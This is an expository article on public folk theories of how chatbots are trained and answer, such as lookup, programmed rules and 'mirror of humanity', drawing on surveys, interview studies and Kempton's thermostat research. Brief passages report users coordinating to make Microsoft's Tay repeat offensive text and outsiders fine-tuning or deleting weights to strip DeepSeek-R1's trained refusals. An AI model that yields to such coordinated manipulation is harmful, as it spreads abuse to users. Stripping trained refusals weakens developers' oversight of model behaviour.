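# Folk theories of how language models learn, and their effect on public debate about AI alignment

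## How language models are trained, and what a folk theory is

A large language model is a computer program that produces text one small piece at a time. Its output depends on its weights, billions of numbers that developers set by running a training procedure over a very large body of writing. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are products built around such models. Most people who use them have some informal idea of why they answer as they do. Some suppose that programmers wrote the replies or the rules behind them, and others that the machine looks up its answers. People may also see a model as a reflection of humanity, a mind that learns from its conversations, or a neutral machine with safety rules added. A folk theory is an informal explanation of this kind, which guides what people expect of a system and what they do with it.

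AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue what their developers, users or society intend. Developers do much of this work through training, so folk theories about training may affect public debate about alignment. Someone who asks for a chatbot without filters, resents a refusal or is unconcerned by a warning about misaligned AI probably assumes something about where the system's behaviour comes from. It is harder to establish whether that assumption causes the opinion, and researchers have studied such effects far less often than they have measured the assumptions themselves.

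### Pretraining

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In pretraining, the first stage, software feeds the model passages from the training text and has it assign a probability to every token that could come next. The software then checks which token came next and computes a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. A probability of 0.2 gives a penalty of about 1.6, and a probability of 0.5 gives about 0.7. An automatic procedure adjusts the model's weights slightly to lower the penalty, then moves on to more text. The average penalty is called next-token cross-entropy.

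People write the code for this procedure and choose the texts, but nobody writes a rule for answering a question about the moon. Training on sentences about Apollo 11 changes the same weights as training on recipes and court rulings. In *Six misconceptions about large language models*, the psychologist Zhicheng Lin (2026) describes the result as an approximation to how language continues, given what came before, rather than a table of canned completions.

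A model at this point is a base model, and it can respond oddly to requests. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) compared two models' responses to a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences. GPT-3, the base model, returned more requests of the same sort, for explanations of gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution. This is a sensible way to continue the text, since a line like that could easily come from a list of exercises, and pretraining had given the model no particular tendency to answer instead.

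### Post-training

The push comes from post-training. Developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning, in which people write sample requests with good answers and the model is trained on them much as before. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), which documents the training of the OLMo models, describes fine-tuning on pairs of prompts and responses with the same next-token penalty. A labeler might write a short, child-friendly paragraph about astronauts, and the weights shift so that answers of that kind become more probable. The resulting change in the model's tendencies also affects its answers to requests that no labeler saw.

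Comparisons need more machinery. For the post-trained model in OpenAI's example, InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, first used written answers and then had people rank the model's outputs. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use such rankings to train a second model, the reward model, which gives each answer a score r. They fit the scores so that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B is

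1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and a one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to about 73%. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model's weights to raise the scores of its answers, typically with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) achieves a similar result without a separate reward model. As *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) shows, the same preference formula lets developers train the language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

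A third source of feedback is a program that checks answers. *OLMo-Detect* calls this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. It suits mathematics, or instructions where a program can test whether the model followed them. For the moon request, a program could count the sentences, but it could hardly tell whether a six-year-old would understand them.

*Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, lists among the limits of the early work that the labelers, who wrote and ranked answers, were not representative and that the data was almost entirely English. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* puts RLHF at 100 million to 10 billion tokens, while pretraining commonly runs to trillions. This smaller amount of text can still have a large effect. InstructGPT's reply to the moon request begins "People went to the moon", and a user would notice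 that difference before any other. All these methods alter the weights that pretraining set, which is why Lin rejects the idea of a removable safety layer over a neutral model.

### Deployment

When somebody types the moon request into a finished chatbot, the weights stay fixed. The provider's software assembles a longer text around the request. This text usually opens with a system prompt, which contains instructions the provider's staff wrote in ordinary language, perhaps about tone or topics to avoid. The software may also add documents from a web search (retrieval) and notes saved from earlier conversations (stored memory). The model then assigns a probability to each possible next token, a selection rule picks one, and the cycle repeats until the answer is complete.

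External filters are separate programs outside this cycle that check requests to the model or its answers. A provider can add or remove them without retraining the model. Lin's example is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with publicly available weights. In the official app, filters on the company's servers interrupt or overwrite replies on politically sensitive topics, and training has also made the model itself avoid some of those topics. A user who gets no answer sees much the same thing in both cases. Lin notes that when a model's weights are private, outsiders cannot readily distinguish the effects of filters from those of training.

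Users often report that a chatbot has learned something from them. Suppose a parent asks a chatbot to explain rockets to a child, then adds that the child loves trains, and the next answer compares a rocket to a locomotive. The remark about trains was part of the text the model received, and the model's weights did not change. *Large Language Models* likewise distinguishes instruction tuning, which changes the weights, from learning from material in the prompt, which does not. A provider may save the fact about trains and insert it into later prompts, which also leaves the weights unchanged. It may instead keep the whole conversation and train on it, which changes the weights, but only in a later version of the model.

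| Stage | What people write | Do the model's weights change? |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | The training code and the source texts; no rule about moon landings | Yes, repeatedly, to predict the next token |
| Example answers | A good reply to this request or to similar ones | Yes, towards replies of that kind |
| Preferences and automatic checks | Rankings of replies; code that tests them | Yes, towards replies with higher scores |
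| System prompt | Instructions in ordinary language | No |
| External filter | Rules, or examples for training a separate classifier | No |
| Retrieval and stored memory | Web pages, files, saved notes | No |
| The conversation | The request itself | No, unless the provider later trains on it |

Several popular views can be partly right. People do write instructions for chatbots, and some chatbots do look things up. The mistake is to treat one row of the table as the full explanation.

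### Lin's four distinctions

Lin offers four distinctions for identifying such mistakes, and counts a claim about language models as a misconception when it treats the two sides of a distinction as the same and so encourages a wrong inference.

One distinction is between the training objective and the deployed system. "It only predicts the next word" is a fair description of pretraining, but it doesn't tell us much about what a product can do, because post-training changes the predictions and tools change how they are used. Lin cites GeneGPT, a language model connected to genetics databases, which scored 0.83 on a genomics benchmark where models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. Those scores come from different models, so a cleaner comparison is GPT-4 with and without retrieved text in its prompt. Adding the text raised its accuracy by between 32.6% and 49.0% on FreshQA, a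 set of questions that test up-to-date knowledge.

Lin also distinguishes the learned distribution from a single sample. A model assigns probabilities to a vast number of possible replies, but a user sees only one. The selection rule may always take the most probable token, or it may draw at random among the likelier ones, with a setting called temperature controlling how often less probable tokens are chosen. The same question about the moon landing, asked five times, may therefore get five different answers. This makes a screenshot of one reply weak evidence of what a model "thinks", and most viral examples of chatbot bias have this weakness. Lin adds that much of the familiar cautious assistant's voice comes from default settings and system prompts.

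The third distinction is among kinds of memory. Parametric memory is the information that training leaves in the weights, in lossy, compressed form. Contextual memory is the text the model is currently processing, up to a fixed limit. External memory is information the product stores elsewhere, such as logs, user profiles and documents, and adds to the model's context when its software selects it as relevant. Someone who says a chatbot remembers them and someone who says it remembers nothing can both be right if they mean different kinds of memory.

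Finally, Lin separates competence at tasks from agency, meaning beliefs, desires and intentions of the sort people have. A model can explain the moon landing well without wanting the child to understand. Lin holds that current models lack unified beliefs and conscious experience, but says the framework leaves open whether they genuinely understand. Engineers can inspect where a product stores data, but whether a system has beliefs is partly a philosophical question, so a reader can accept Lin's other three distinctions, about objectives, samples and memory, and still dispute this one.

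### What makes an explanation a folk theory

The term "folk theory" comes from anthropology. In *Two Theories of Home Heat Control*, Kempton (1986) used "folk" to mean that a social group shares the theory and that people acquire it from everyday experience or from one another. He used "theory" to mean that it uses abstractions which apply to many similar situations, allow predictions and guide behaviour. Kempton contrasted folk theories with institutionalized ones, which specialists learn from scientific literature or controlled experiments.

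Folk theories are easy to confuse with related ideas such as mental models. A mental model is a person's internal representation of a system, used to predict what the system will do. It can be private and can concern a single product, whereas Kempton treats folk theories as shared and, in the book version of *Two theories of home heat control* (1987), classes them as a type of cultural model. Researchers use the terms inconsistently. Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2027), in *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, the proposal for a coming workshop, complain that the field often uses the two interchangeably. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), a study of flattering chatbots, "mental model" refers to people's beliefs about which errors matter in a piece of machine-learning code, not to beliefs about how chatbots work.

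Folk theories differ from metaphors, attitudes and factual errors. A metaphor may or may not carry a theory. Someone who calls a chatbot a parrot is using a metaphor, and is reasoning from a theory only if they conclude, for example, that it cannot answer a question nobody has asked before. An attitude is a feeling for or against something, and people can dislike AI intensely without having any view on training. Folk theories can be true, unlike factual errors, which are single false beliefs. Someone who wrongly believes that Google makes ChatGPT can infer little from that about what the chatbot will do next.

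Kempton reports the education researcher Andrea diSessa's view that a lay theory of physics may look coherent but is really a collection of fragments, each brought to mind by particular situations. Kempton thought that people's ideas in the thermostat interviews were more connected than that, but conceded that the word "theory" may overstate how consistent people's ideas are. The same doubt applies to people's ideas about chatbots. Someone who speaks of databases when asked about facts, and of moods when asked about tone, may hold two theories, one muddled theory, or no settled theory.

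### The thermostat study

Kempton studied how people decide where to set the heating at home. Nobody has to study thermostats at school, but many people adjust one every day, so they must have some idea of how it works. Kempton used general interviews with 30 Michigan households, 8 closer interviews with 12 people, and automatic recordings of thermostat settings in 26 New Jersey houses over two years.

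Kempton describes two theories of how a home thermostat works. In the feedback theory, which is roughly what engineers say, the thermostat turns the furnace on when the room is colder than the setting and off when it is warm enough. In the valve theory, the dial controls the rate at which the furnace produces heat. A well-educated man in his thirties, whom Kempton calls Bill, compared it to a car's accelerator, saying that the further you push, the more power the system puts out. The valve theory was wrong for ordinary American furnaces of the time, which ran at one rate. A higher setting only made them run longer.

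Two of the 12 people held the valve theory in full, and at least three more held part of it. In a separate Welsh study of 38 rural houses, 62% of residents said that a cold house would warm up faster with the thermostat turned all the way up. Kempton had no national survey, but he estimated from these and similar figures that 25% to 50% of Americans used at least part of the valve theory. He suspected that most people combined the two theories.

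The valve theory was wrong, but it worked surprisingly well. People who held it turned the heating up in colder weather, which is correct in many houses because outlying rooms cool down even when the thermostat holds its own room steady. Someone who comes in from the cold and turns the dial past the usual mark will feel comfortable sooner, because walls, furniture and clothes warm up more slowly than the air. The theory also implies that a lower setting at night saves fuel, which is true, but the actual reason is that a cooler house loses less heat through its walls. One woman's husband, reasoning from the feedback theory, wrongly concluded that reheating the house would use up whatever the night had saved. But the valve theory also encouraged people to adjust the dial constantly, and anyone who forgot to turn it back down wasted energy.

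The study's weak point is the link between belief and behaviour. One New Jersey household changed its thermostat almost hourly while awake, as a valve theorist might, but Kempton had no interviews from those houses and acknowledged that a family quarrel over the temperature could produce the same record. A later British field trial, *Revisiting home heat control theories through a UK care home field trial*, logged the radiator settings of 47 flats for a year and found that about a quarter of households hardly touched the controls, so their theories could have guided few adjustments.

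Kempton concluded that a theory good for designing thermostats may not be the best one for using them. The reverse is also true of chatbots. Someone who believes that a chatbot looks everything up can use it quite successfully, but that belief can badly mislead them about whether a company should train a model differently. Debates about alignment require the public to judge design, and using a chatbot gives people little practice in that.

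### Experts' folk theories

Under Kempton's definition, expertise and folk theory come from different sources. Lin instead uses "folk" to describe a way of explaining, whoever uses it, and the same researcher can hold both informal and technical accounts. "Stochastic parrots", for instance, began as shorthand for a wide-ranging critique of scale, data and social harm, and "a blurry JPEG of the Web" began as an analogy with file compression. According to Lin, they became folk theories when people detached them from those arguments and used them as complete descriptions.

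Institutions do the same. As of April 2026, the publisher SAGE and the Association for Psychological Science had policies telling authors that language models "are unable to replicate human creative and critical thinking". Lin objects that this treats creativity as all-or-nothing, when an editor needs to know how reliable a given system is at a given task. Even researchers who study the public's ideas bring their own. *Where Information Comes From*, by the Center for News, Technology & Innovation (CNTI), corrects its interviewees by stating that chatbots answer from patterns and algorithms, not from reasoning. But a model that works through a proof step by step is also predicting tokens, so the mechanism alone doesn't settle whether "reasoning" is the right word for the result.

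### Finding out what people believe

Folk theories are often tacit, so researchers have to draw them out, and the method they use affects what they find. *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (Sanchez, Vereschak and Deroy, 2026) reviews 88 studies of people's mental models of AI and finds that the choice of method depended more on the type of system and the habits of the research community than on any theory of what a mental model is. Sanchez, Yun and colleagues add that each method carries its own assumptions, which makes results hard to compare.

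Of the common methods, only multiple-choice questions readily yield national percentages, but they typically err by recording beliefs that respondents don't hold. In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute and Tavern Research asked 2,301 American adults what an AI does when it answers a question. *How do people think AI works* (2026), a blog analysis of the data, gives shares for four answers that add up to exactly 100%, so respondents apparently couldn't say "don't know" and had to pick one answer even if they had no theory or a mixture of several. Earlier questions can also affect the answers. In an American study that Kempton cites, researchers asked 43 students whether they would turn a thermostat past the desired temperature to heat a house faster. The share who would ranged from 24% to 46%, depending on which comparable situations the researchers had asked about first.

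The wording of survey questions also causes problems. When Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) asked what technology first comes to mind at the mention of AI, chatbots were the most common answer, but about one person in ten named robots or science fiction. People asked how "AI" learns may therefore be thinking of different technologies. The answers that researchers count as correct can also be too simple. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them*, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether participants had absorbed an explanation of language models. One item asked how the models generate text, and its options were copying, search engines, strict rules and repeatedly predicting "the next most likely word". Another item distinguished always taking the most probable word from sampling among several, so an attentive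 participant had reason to hesitate over the prediction option in the first. Ticking an answer also doesn't show how strongly someone believes it, so *Invisible Saboteurs* had people rate their confidence in 12 true-or-false statements before and after using a chatbot. This works well for measuring change, provided the researchers already know which statements to list.

Researchers can avoid suggesting answers by asking people for their own metaphors for AI. They then sort the replies, and with enough of them can track a whole population over time. But they risk mistaking a figure of speech for a theory. CNTI's interviewees often said that chatbots "think" or "read". Some clearly meant this as shorthand. Others seemed to mean it literally, and assumed that the chatbot had read and understood the pages it linked to, so they saw no need to open the links. Researchers cannot tell these two groups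 apart from a one-line metaphor on a survey form.

Focus groups let people explain themselves at length and in their own words. Li, Kim and Lou (2026), in *Into the black box*, used them to study how laypeople explain chatbots, and found that participants built theories by interpreting terms such as "machine learning", drawing on their own use and comparing chatbots with familiar objects. These findings also suggest a weakness in the method. When one participant offers a good comparison, the others can use it in their own theories, so the transcript may show agreement that the discussion created.

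Interviews with screen sharing come closest to observing behaviour. For CNTI's *Chatbots for News* (2026), researchers interviewed 53 people in the United States and India in October 2025, all of whom used chatbots at least weekly and followed the news. CNTI's *About This Study* describes hour-long interviews in which participants spent part of the time using a chatbot on screen and talking through what they were doing. This has a considerable advantage over relying on memory, since well over half of the interviewees said a chatbot had given them wrong information at some time, but few could describe a case. The interviews cannot show how common a behaviour is. CNTI generally reported any theme that three people in one country shared, and declined to give percentages for behaviour. It also warned that its staff's own attachment to journalism may have influenced the conversations.

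Long interviews can also create the theories that researchers are looking for. Di Lodovico and colleagues (2025), in *How do people develop folk theories of Generative AI Text-to-Image Models*, asked 20 people to explain the pictures that the image generator Stable Diffusion produced. Their explanations varied widely, and some attributed mental states to the model, but some of the 20 may not have thought about the matter before. Kempton had this problem with Bill, who said early on that he was ignorant about thermostats and then described a detailed theory of them. When Kempton pressed him about the furnace in his parents' house, which seemed to turn itself on and off at night, Bill worked out a partial feedback theory on the spot. Seven months later, he told Kempton that he had not had that theory "until your questioning forced it upon me", and that he had since forgotten it and probably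 gone back to using the dial as before.

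## The belief that chatbots follow written rules or look answers up

Most familiar software either follows rules programmers wrote or looks up stored records. A tax calculator applies rates that somebody typed in, and a library catalogue finds the entry that matches a title. It is natural to assume a chatbot does one or the other.

In the programmed-rules view, people wrote the rules or replies that a chatbot follows. In the lookup view, the chatbot retrieves stored answers from a database. Suppose a shop's chatbot tells a customer that she can't return shoes after 40 days. If she holds the programmed-rules view, she thinks an employee chose that reply or a rule that produces it. If she holds the lookup view, she thinks the chatbot found the reply on file, and she may have no opinion about who put it there. She can hold both views, since an employee could write a reply and save it for the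 chatbot to find. Many older customer-service chatbots worked roughly like that, so people who got their ideas from those programs were partly right about them, but language models are a different technology.

### The Searchlight survey

The most direct evidence of how common these views are comes from the August 2025 survey by the Searchlight Institute and Tavern Research. They weighted their American sample to match the national population, and gave a margin of error of 3.2 percentage points. About 30% of the sample used chatbots at least sometimes, and 42% had never used one. Respondents had a fair idea of what a chatbot is for, since 86% knew that it writes and answers questions in text. They did much worse on two questions about how it works, for which *How do people think AI works* gives these results:

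| Question | Answer chosen | Share | View it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| How does AI learn to write? | It read huge amounts of text | 39% | Neither (the most accurate answer) |
| | Programmers wrote rules for writing | 33% | Programmed-rules |
| | People typed in answers to millions of questions | 23% | Both |
| What does AI do when it answers? | It guesses the next words from learned patterns | 28% | Neither (the most accurate answer) |
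| | It looks up the exact answer in a database | 45% | Lookup |
| | It follows a script of prewritten responses | 21% | Both |
| | A person in the background writes the answer | 6% | Neither, though a person decides |

Many people combine ideas about how chatbots learn and how they answer. On learning, 56% chose an answer in which people supplied the rules or the replies, but only 27% chose the script or the hidden writer when asked about answering. So at least 29% of respondents said that people supplied the material and then picked the database or prediction. Many of them may imagine a machine that searches a database filled by people. By the same arithmetic, at least 11% said that AI learned by reading and then rejected prediction. These people are roughly right about training, but may think of it as storing texts to look up later. The true overlaps could be much larger.

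The 45% figure for the database option probably overstates how many people firmly believe that chatbots look answers up. Respondents apparently had to pick an option, so the figure includes guesses. Some chatbots also search the web before they answer, and none of the four options described that. A person who had seen a chatbot list its search results might reasonably have chosen the database as the closest option.

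College graduates and frequent users were more likely than others to give the right answer about learning. Generation Z did best of any age group, while older people leaned towards the belief that chatbots follow rules written by programmers, perhaps because they formed their ideas about computers when most software worked that way.

Regular users answered the question about how chatbots produce answers in almost the same way as the whole sample, with 27% choosing prediction and 44% choosing the database. People can learn from the news that AI companies train models on books and websites, but when they use a chatbot, they see only their question and its answer. The screen looks much the same whether the software has fetched the answer or composed it.

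People often use chatbots to find information, which probably encourages the belief that chatbots look answers up. In YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026), a survey of 1,082 Americans, 60% had used AI to "look up the answer to a question", while 40% had used it to clarify a complex topic. Which?, a British consumer group, found in September 2025 that 55% of people who used AI search in their personal lives did so for knowledge or advice on a subject. The phrase "look up" suggests that the answer existed before the question was asked, though people can use it without having any theory of how chatbots work.

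Searchlight also asked about "hallucination", the usual term for a model confidently making things up. Only 51% knew what it meant, while 21% thought it meant that the AI "creates images in its mind" and 18% that too many questions had overwhelmed it. Users and non-users scored about the same, at 49% and 52%. *How do people think AI works* concludes that half the public does not know that AI can make things up, but the question tested knowledge of the term, and people can expect errors without knowing the word for them. In Britain, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) surveyed the public between November 2025 and March 2026. Its *Public Engagement Survey* found that 74% were concerned that information from AI might be inaccurate. The most commonly named benefit was easier access to information or advice, at 47%. Many people evidently see chatbots as a convenient source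 that is sometimes wrong, as they might see a search engine.

### How users treat linked sources

In focus groups and interviews, Li and colleagues found that participants had theories about where a chatbot's knowledge comes from and how it works, what characteristics it has, and what to expect of it. They concluded that these theories shaped how people used chatbots. For instance, someone who likens a chatbot to a search engine might type in keywords, while someone who thinks of it as a programmed machine might look for the exact command that works. It is hard to tell from a discussion whether the belief came before the habit, since people may also come to think of a chatbot as a search engine because they use it to search.

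Several people CNTI interviewed in India described chatbots as looking answers up. One called them "nothing but a library" that picks up information people have stored. Others said chatbots collect data from "sources like Google and YouTube". One interviewee used Perplexity, a chatbot built around web search, to avoid the one-sided opinions of officials and news channels, and considered its combination of many sources neutral.

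Most interviewees in both countries treated linked sources as proof that an answer was accurate. They typically opened the list of sources or hovered over the links, judged the answer by the names they saw, and checked no further. An American interviewee saw no need to check because "you can always double check if you want to". But a model writes new text with the page in its context, so a link to a reputable page may follow a sentence that the page does not support. Relying on the source's name would make sense if the chatbot copied its answer from the page. Only one interviewee, also an American, wondered how much of an answer came from each source, and suggested that a chatbot giving Fox News 70% of the weight against CNN should try an even split.

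Interviewees checked some answers, usually when one contradicted what they already thought or when a mistake would have serious consequences. People asking about their legal rights, for example, went to government or law firm websites. Their most common check was to ask a second chatbot, which is a weak test if both models learned the same error from similar text. Some people told the chatbot to use only "verified" sources. That may improve the list of links, but the user still has to assume that the answer matches the sources.

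Most of the errors that CNTI's researchers watched people deal with were the kind one would expect from a chatbot that looks answers up, since its sources could be out of date. One person had received last year's American football schedule, and another noticed that every linked article dated from early 2024. These interviewees caught the problem because they already knew the subject, and they responded with a more specific request. An answer that misreported a current page would be harder to spot, since the user would have to open the link.

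CNTI traces people's trust in links to the assumption that a chatbot reads and understands its sources. People who trust links without opening them may therefore think the chatbot looks answers up in a database, or they may think it reads carefully. They may also just be in a hurry, as people often leave links unopened on ordinary websites.

### Whether the lookup view causes misplaced trust

*How do people think AI works* suggests that the database belief may underlie many problems with AI misinformation, because people who think a chatbot retrieves verified facts will trust it too much. This is plausible, but the analysis does not compare how much people with different beliefs trusted chatbots.

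A Polish study comes closer to a test. In *Mechanism Awareness and Unverified Reliance on Generative AI for Health Information*, Wójcik, Rulkiewicz and Domienik-Karłowicz (2026) analysed questionnaires from 3,348 adults, of whom 2,590 had used chatbots for health questions. They scored each person's awareness of how chatbots produce answers from 0 to 3, and asked whether people had followed a chatbot's health advice without checking it. In the raw figures, the two had almost no association (the odds ratio was 0.98, where 1 means none). After the researchers adjusted for how often people used chatbots and for six other characteristics, the odds ratio fell to 0.61, meaning that greater awareness went with 39% lower odds of acting on advice unchecked.

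The result probably changed because frequent users know more about chatbots and also follow their advice more often, so the two tendencies cancel out in the raw figures. The adjustment removes a distortion if frequent use leads people both to learn about chatbots and to rely on them, but it hides part of the effect of knowledge if learning how chatbots work makes people use them more. The result also shifted to 0.81 when the researchers adjusted for how often people used chatbots for health instead of for everything. They recruited through an open link, which attracted too many users of health chatbots for the sample to represent Poland. Participants also reported their own behaviour.

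Wójcik and colleagues found a much stronger association between how people judged an answer and whether they stopped searching. Chatbot answers can seem credible because they are detailed, coherent and personal, and greater reliance on such features was associated with 3.75 times the odds of ending the search after a convincing answer. A person could know that a chatbot predicts words and still be persuaded by a fluent reply.

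Knowing how AI works and knowing how reliable it is may be largely separate. Greussing, Guenther and colleagues (2025), in *The perception and use of generative AI for science-related information search*, surveyed 4,320 people in Australia, Denmark, Germany, Israel, South Korea, Taiwan and the United States in mid-2023. Respondents answered "true", "false" or "I don't know" to nine statements. They averaged 3.5 out of 6 on how AI functions and 1.5 out of 3 on the quality of the information it provides. Guessing true or false every time would give averages of 3 and 1.5, though many people answered "I don't know", which scored zero. The two scores had a correlation of only 0.20.

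People who regularly used ChatGPT to look for information about science scored 0.7 points higher than non-users on how AI functions. They scored higher on the quality of its information only in Israel. This resembles the Searchlight result, where experience was associated with some knowledge of the technology but not reliably with a better sense of how far to trust its answers. The survey is three years old, and its true-or-false statements cannot show how many people believed that chatbots look answers up or follow programmed rules.

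There is some evidence that technical knowledge helps. *GenAI-101*, a survey of 568 undergraduates, found that students often overestimated what chatbots could do, but those who knew more about how generative AI works judged its abilities more accurately. This may be because students who are good at one kind of question are also good at the other. This result and the Polish one can both be correct, because judging a chatbot's abilities on a questionnaire is easier than stopping to check an answer that looks right.

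### Web search, system prompts and invented citations

Each view is accurate about some parts of a chatbot. For example, when someone asks about this weekend's football, some chatbots search the web. The software retrieves pages, so the lookup view correctly explains how the chatbot can report a match that was arranged after its training ended, and why it may give last year's date. But the lookup view is wrong about the next step, in which the model composes its answer from the retrieved text and may merge two pages, leave out a qualification or fill a gap with something from its weights. The programmed-rules view is right that engineers wrote the search software, but the engineers did not decide what the answer would be.

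Composing an answer from retrieved text can work very well. Lin cites PaperQA2, a system that finds scientific papers, as a database search could, but also combines them into an answer. On a benchmark of specialist questions about the literature, it had 85.2% precision, compared with 73.8% for PhD-level experts who had full internet access and up to a week for each set of questions.

The programmed-rules view is more accurate about the system prompt. If the prompt includes instructions to keep answers short and to recommend a doctor when anyone asks about medication, then people did write rules for the model. This explains why a chatbot's manner can change overnight and why so many of its answers include the same advice. But these rules are ordinary language that the model has learned to respond to, not code that the computer must execute, so the model may apply a rule too widely or miss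 a case. The prompt also doesn't cover most of the questions people ask. The lookup view explains little here unless the provider puts reference material in the prompt. If the shop in the earlier example pastes in its returns policy, then an employee did write the relevant text, and it is on file. Both views are then nearly right, though the model can still misstate the policy.

Neither view can easily explain an invented citation. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts techniques for examining the inside of models for non-expert audiences, includes a quiz question about a chatbot without web search that cites a court case that does not exist. If the chatbot looked the case up, its database must contain a false entry, which somebody should be able to find and trace to its source. Under the programmed-rules view, someone must have written the fake case or a rule for faking one. Next-token prediction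 does explain the citation. From a great deal of legal writing, a model learns that a citation contains two names, some numbers, a court and a year. It can give a high probability to text of that form whether or not the case is real, and nothing in next-token prediction checks the result against a list of cases.

Another question in *PatchLens* is about a chatbot without web search that gets an answer right. Such a model produces correct and false answers in the same way, by predicting text. One of the options is that the model looked the answer up in "an internal database of facts". This option is tempting because it lets people go on believing that chatbots look up their correct answers, and treat false ones as malfunctions.

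No table could be large enough to hold an answer to every request a chatbot might receive. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens could be given about 10^47 different requests that are ten tokens long. Even if only one in a trillion trillion of them made sense, the table would need about 10^23 answers. This argument does not rule out a program that composes replies from a smaller store of facts. A language model's weights do contain information about the world, but they have no separate entry for each fact that an engineer could open and correct.

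Models sometimes reproduce passages from their training text word for word, especially standard wording and famous passages, which also gives the lookup view some support. Lin argues that most outputs recombine patterns from many sources, and that whether a given output is a copy should be checked case by case. Lin also finds traces of the lookup view in the AI policies of SAGE and the Association for Psychological Science, both of which warn authors that a model may reproduce substantial text from other sources. Lin thinks this puts too much emphasis on copying and too little on more common problems, such as paraphrasing without credit or borrowing the structure of an argument. An editor who relied on text-matching software would miss both.

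### Blame and repair

If a chatbot followed written rules, someone would have written the rule behind a bad answer, and the company could find and delete it. If it looked answers up, the error would be in a record, which whoever keeps the records should correct. When a chatbot invents a citation, there is no such rule or record to fix. The people who chose the training data, decided which answers to reward and released the product without a check on its citations are still responsible. But they made those decisions about the model as a whole, and probably none of them considered that case.

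How easily a company can fix a chatbot depends on which part caused the problem. Staff can delete a line from the system prompt or switch off an external filter, and the change takes effect in the next conversation. Correcting a web page helps only if the chatbot's search finds that page. To change what the model learned in training, developers have to train it further or edit its weights directly, then test whether anything else changed.

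Changing a model's weights can sometimes have nearly the effect people expect from simply deleting a rule, although the method is different. Outsiders have tried to stop DeepSeek-R1, whose weights are public, from avoiding political questions. According to Lin, some groups fine-tuned it on factual answers to the questions it had avoided, while others identified the weights most associated with censorship and removed them. Both methods produced models that refused fewer political questions and largely kept their other abilities. This took research, however, and Lin warns that fine-tuning can bring trade-offs in what a model covers, how it writes and what it refuses.

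In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a tribunal held the airline liable for false information from its chatbot and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot could be separately responsible. A company can therefore be liable for a statement that no employee wrote or approved. *Mata v. Avianca* involved citations to cases that an AI had fabricated, and courts afterwards began ordering lawyers to disclose or certify their use of AI. Lin objects that some of these orders regulate "AI use" in general instead of the specific risk of fabricated sources. An order requiring lawyers to confirm that every case they cite exists would address that risk directly, even if the judge believed that chatbots look answers up in a database.

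Ordinary users' theories may also affect whom they blame. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025) examined how people react to dark patterns, or manipulative designs, in chatbots. Participants explained the chatbots' behaviour in very different ways, and the paper argues that these explanations help determine whether people blame the model, its designers or themselves. Existing distrust of a company could also affect people's theories, by giving them a reason to prefer an explanation in which its staff planned everything.

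*How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) describes a related finding by Rapp, Di Lodovico and Di Caro. People with a background in computer science or long experience of language models treated a nonsensical answer as an error and carried on. Novices saw it as the model's own act, found it uncanny and became more afraid of AI in general. People who believe that chatbots look answers up or follow written rules can easily see a strange answer as an error in a record or a rule. These beliefs may therefore reassure them, even when the cause lies in training and nobody yet knows how to correct it.

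Someone who holds both views may think that when a chatbot refuses a request, the answer is in the database and an employee's rule is blocking it. This can be accurate when an external filter blocks a reply that the model has already written. When the refusal comes from training, the model has not written an answer, although it may well have the information to compose one. This does not show whether people who hold these views resent refusals more. Searchlight's public dataset also covers attitudes towards AI, so a researcher could at least compare the attitudes of people who chose rules, the database or prediction.

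## The belief that a model is a mirror of humanity

People who know that chatbots learn from human writing may see a model as a mirror of whoever did the writing, one that reflects humanity, or the internet, as it is. They are less likely to imagine a database or a rulebook.

The word "mirror" covers three separate claims. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether adult children should look after their elderly parents at home, and it says they should. If she thinks this shows what people in general believe, she sees the model as a mirror of humanity. If she thinks it shows what people have posted online, she sees it as a mirror of the internet. If she suspects the chatbot is repeating an opinion she unintentionally revealed in her question, she sees it as a mirror of its user. These claims can conflict, since if a chatbot agrees with everyone, its answers cannot also reflect what most people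 think.

### Microsoft's Tay

An early public argument about the idea concerned Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter on March 23, 2016. Microsoft gave it the manner of a young American woman and designed it to keep learning from the people who talked to it. Tay was soon praising Hitler and insulting the game designer Zoe Quinn, and Microsoft took it offline after 16 hours.

In *Talking to Bots*, Neff and Nagy (2016) examined 1,000 tweets about Microsoft's chatbot Tay, each by a different user, and described two broad reactions. Some people saw Tay as a victim that reflected the dark side of human behaviour. One wrote that Microsoft had no reason to apologise, because Tay "just held up a mirror to what ppl think is engaging or funny". Others saw Tay as a threat and brought up the *Terminator* films. Neff and Nagy did not count how many people took each view, and users who tweet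 about a chatbot scandal are not a representative sample of the public.

Neff and Nagy concluded that nothing in Tay's design or abilities justified treating it as an objective representation of society. Much of the evidence suggests that Tay reflected some of its users much more than it reflected humanity. Users of the message boards 4chan and 8chan had shared a way to make Tay repeat whatever they typed, and the head of Microsoft Research blamed a "coordinated attack by a subset of people". Microsoft had also built Tay on the technology behind XiaoIce, a chatbot that had 20 million registered users in China and had caused no such scandal. New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm* (2019) points out that speech is more restricted there, so the comparison is imperfect.

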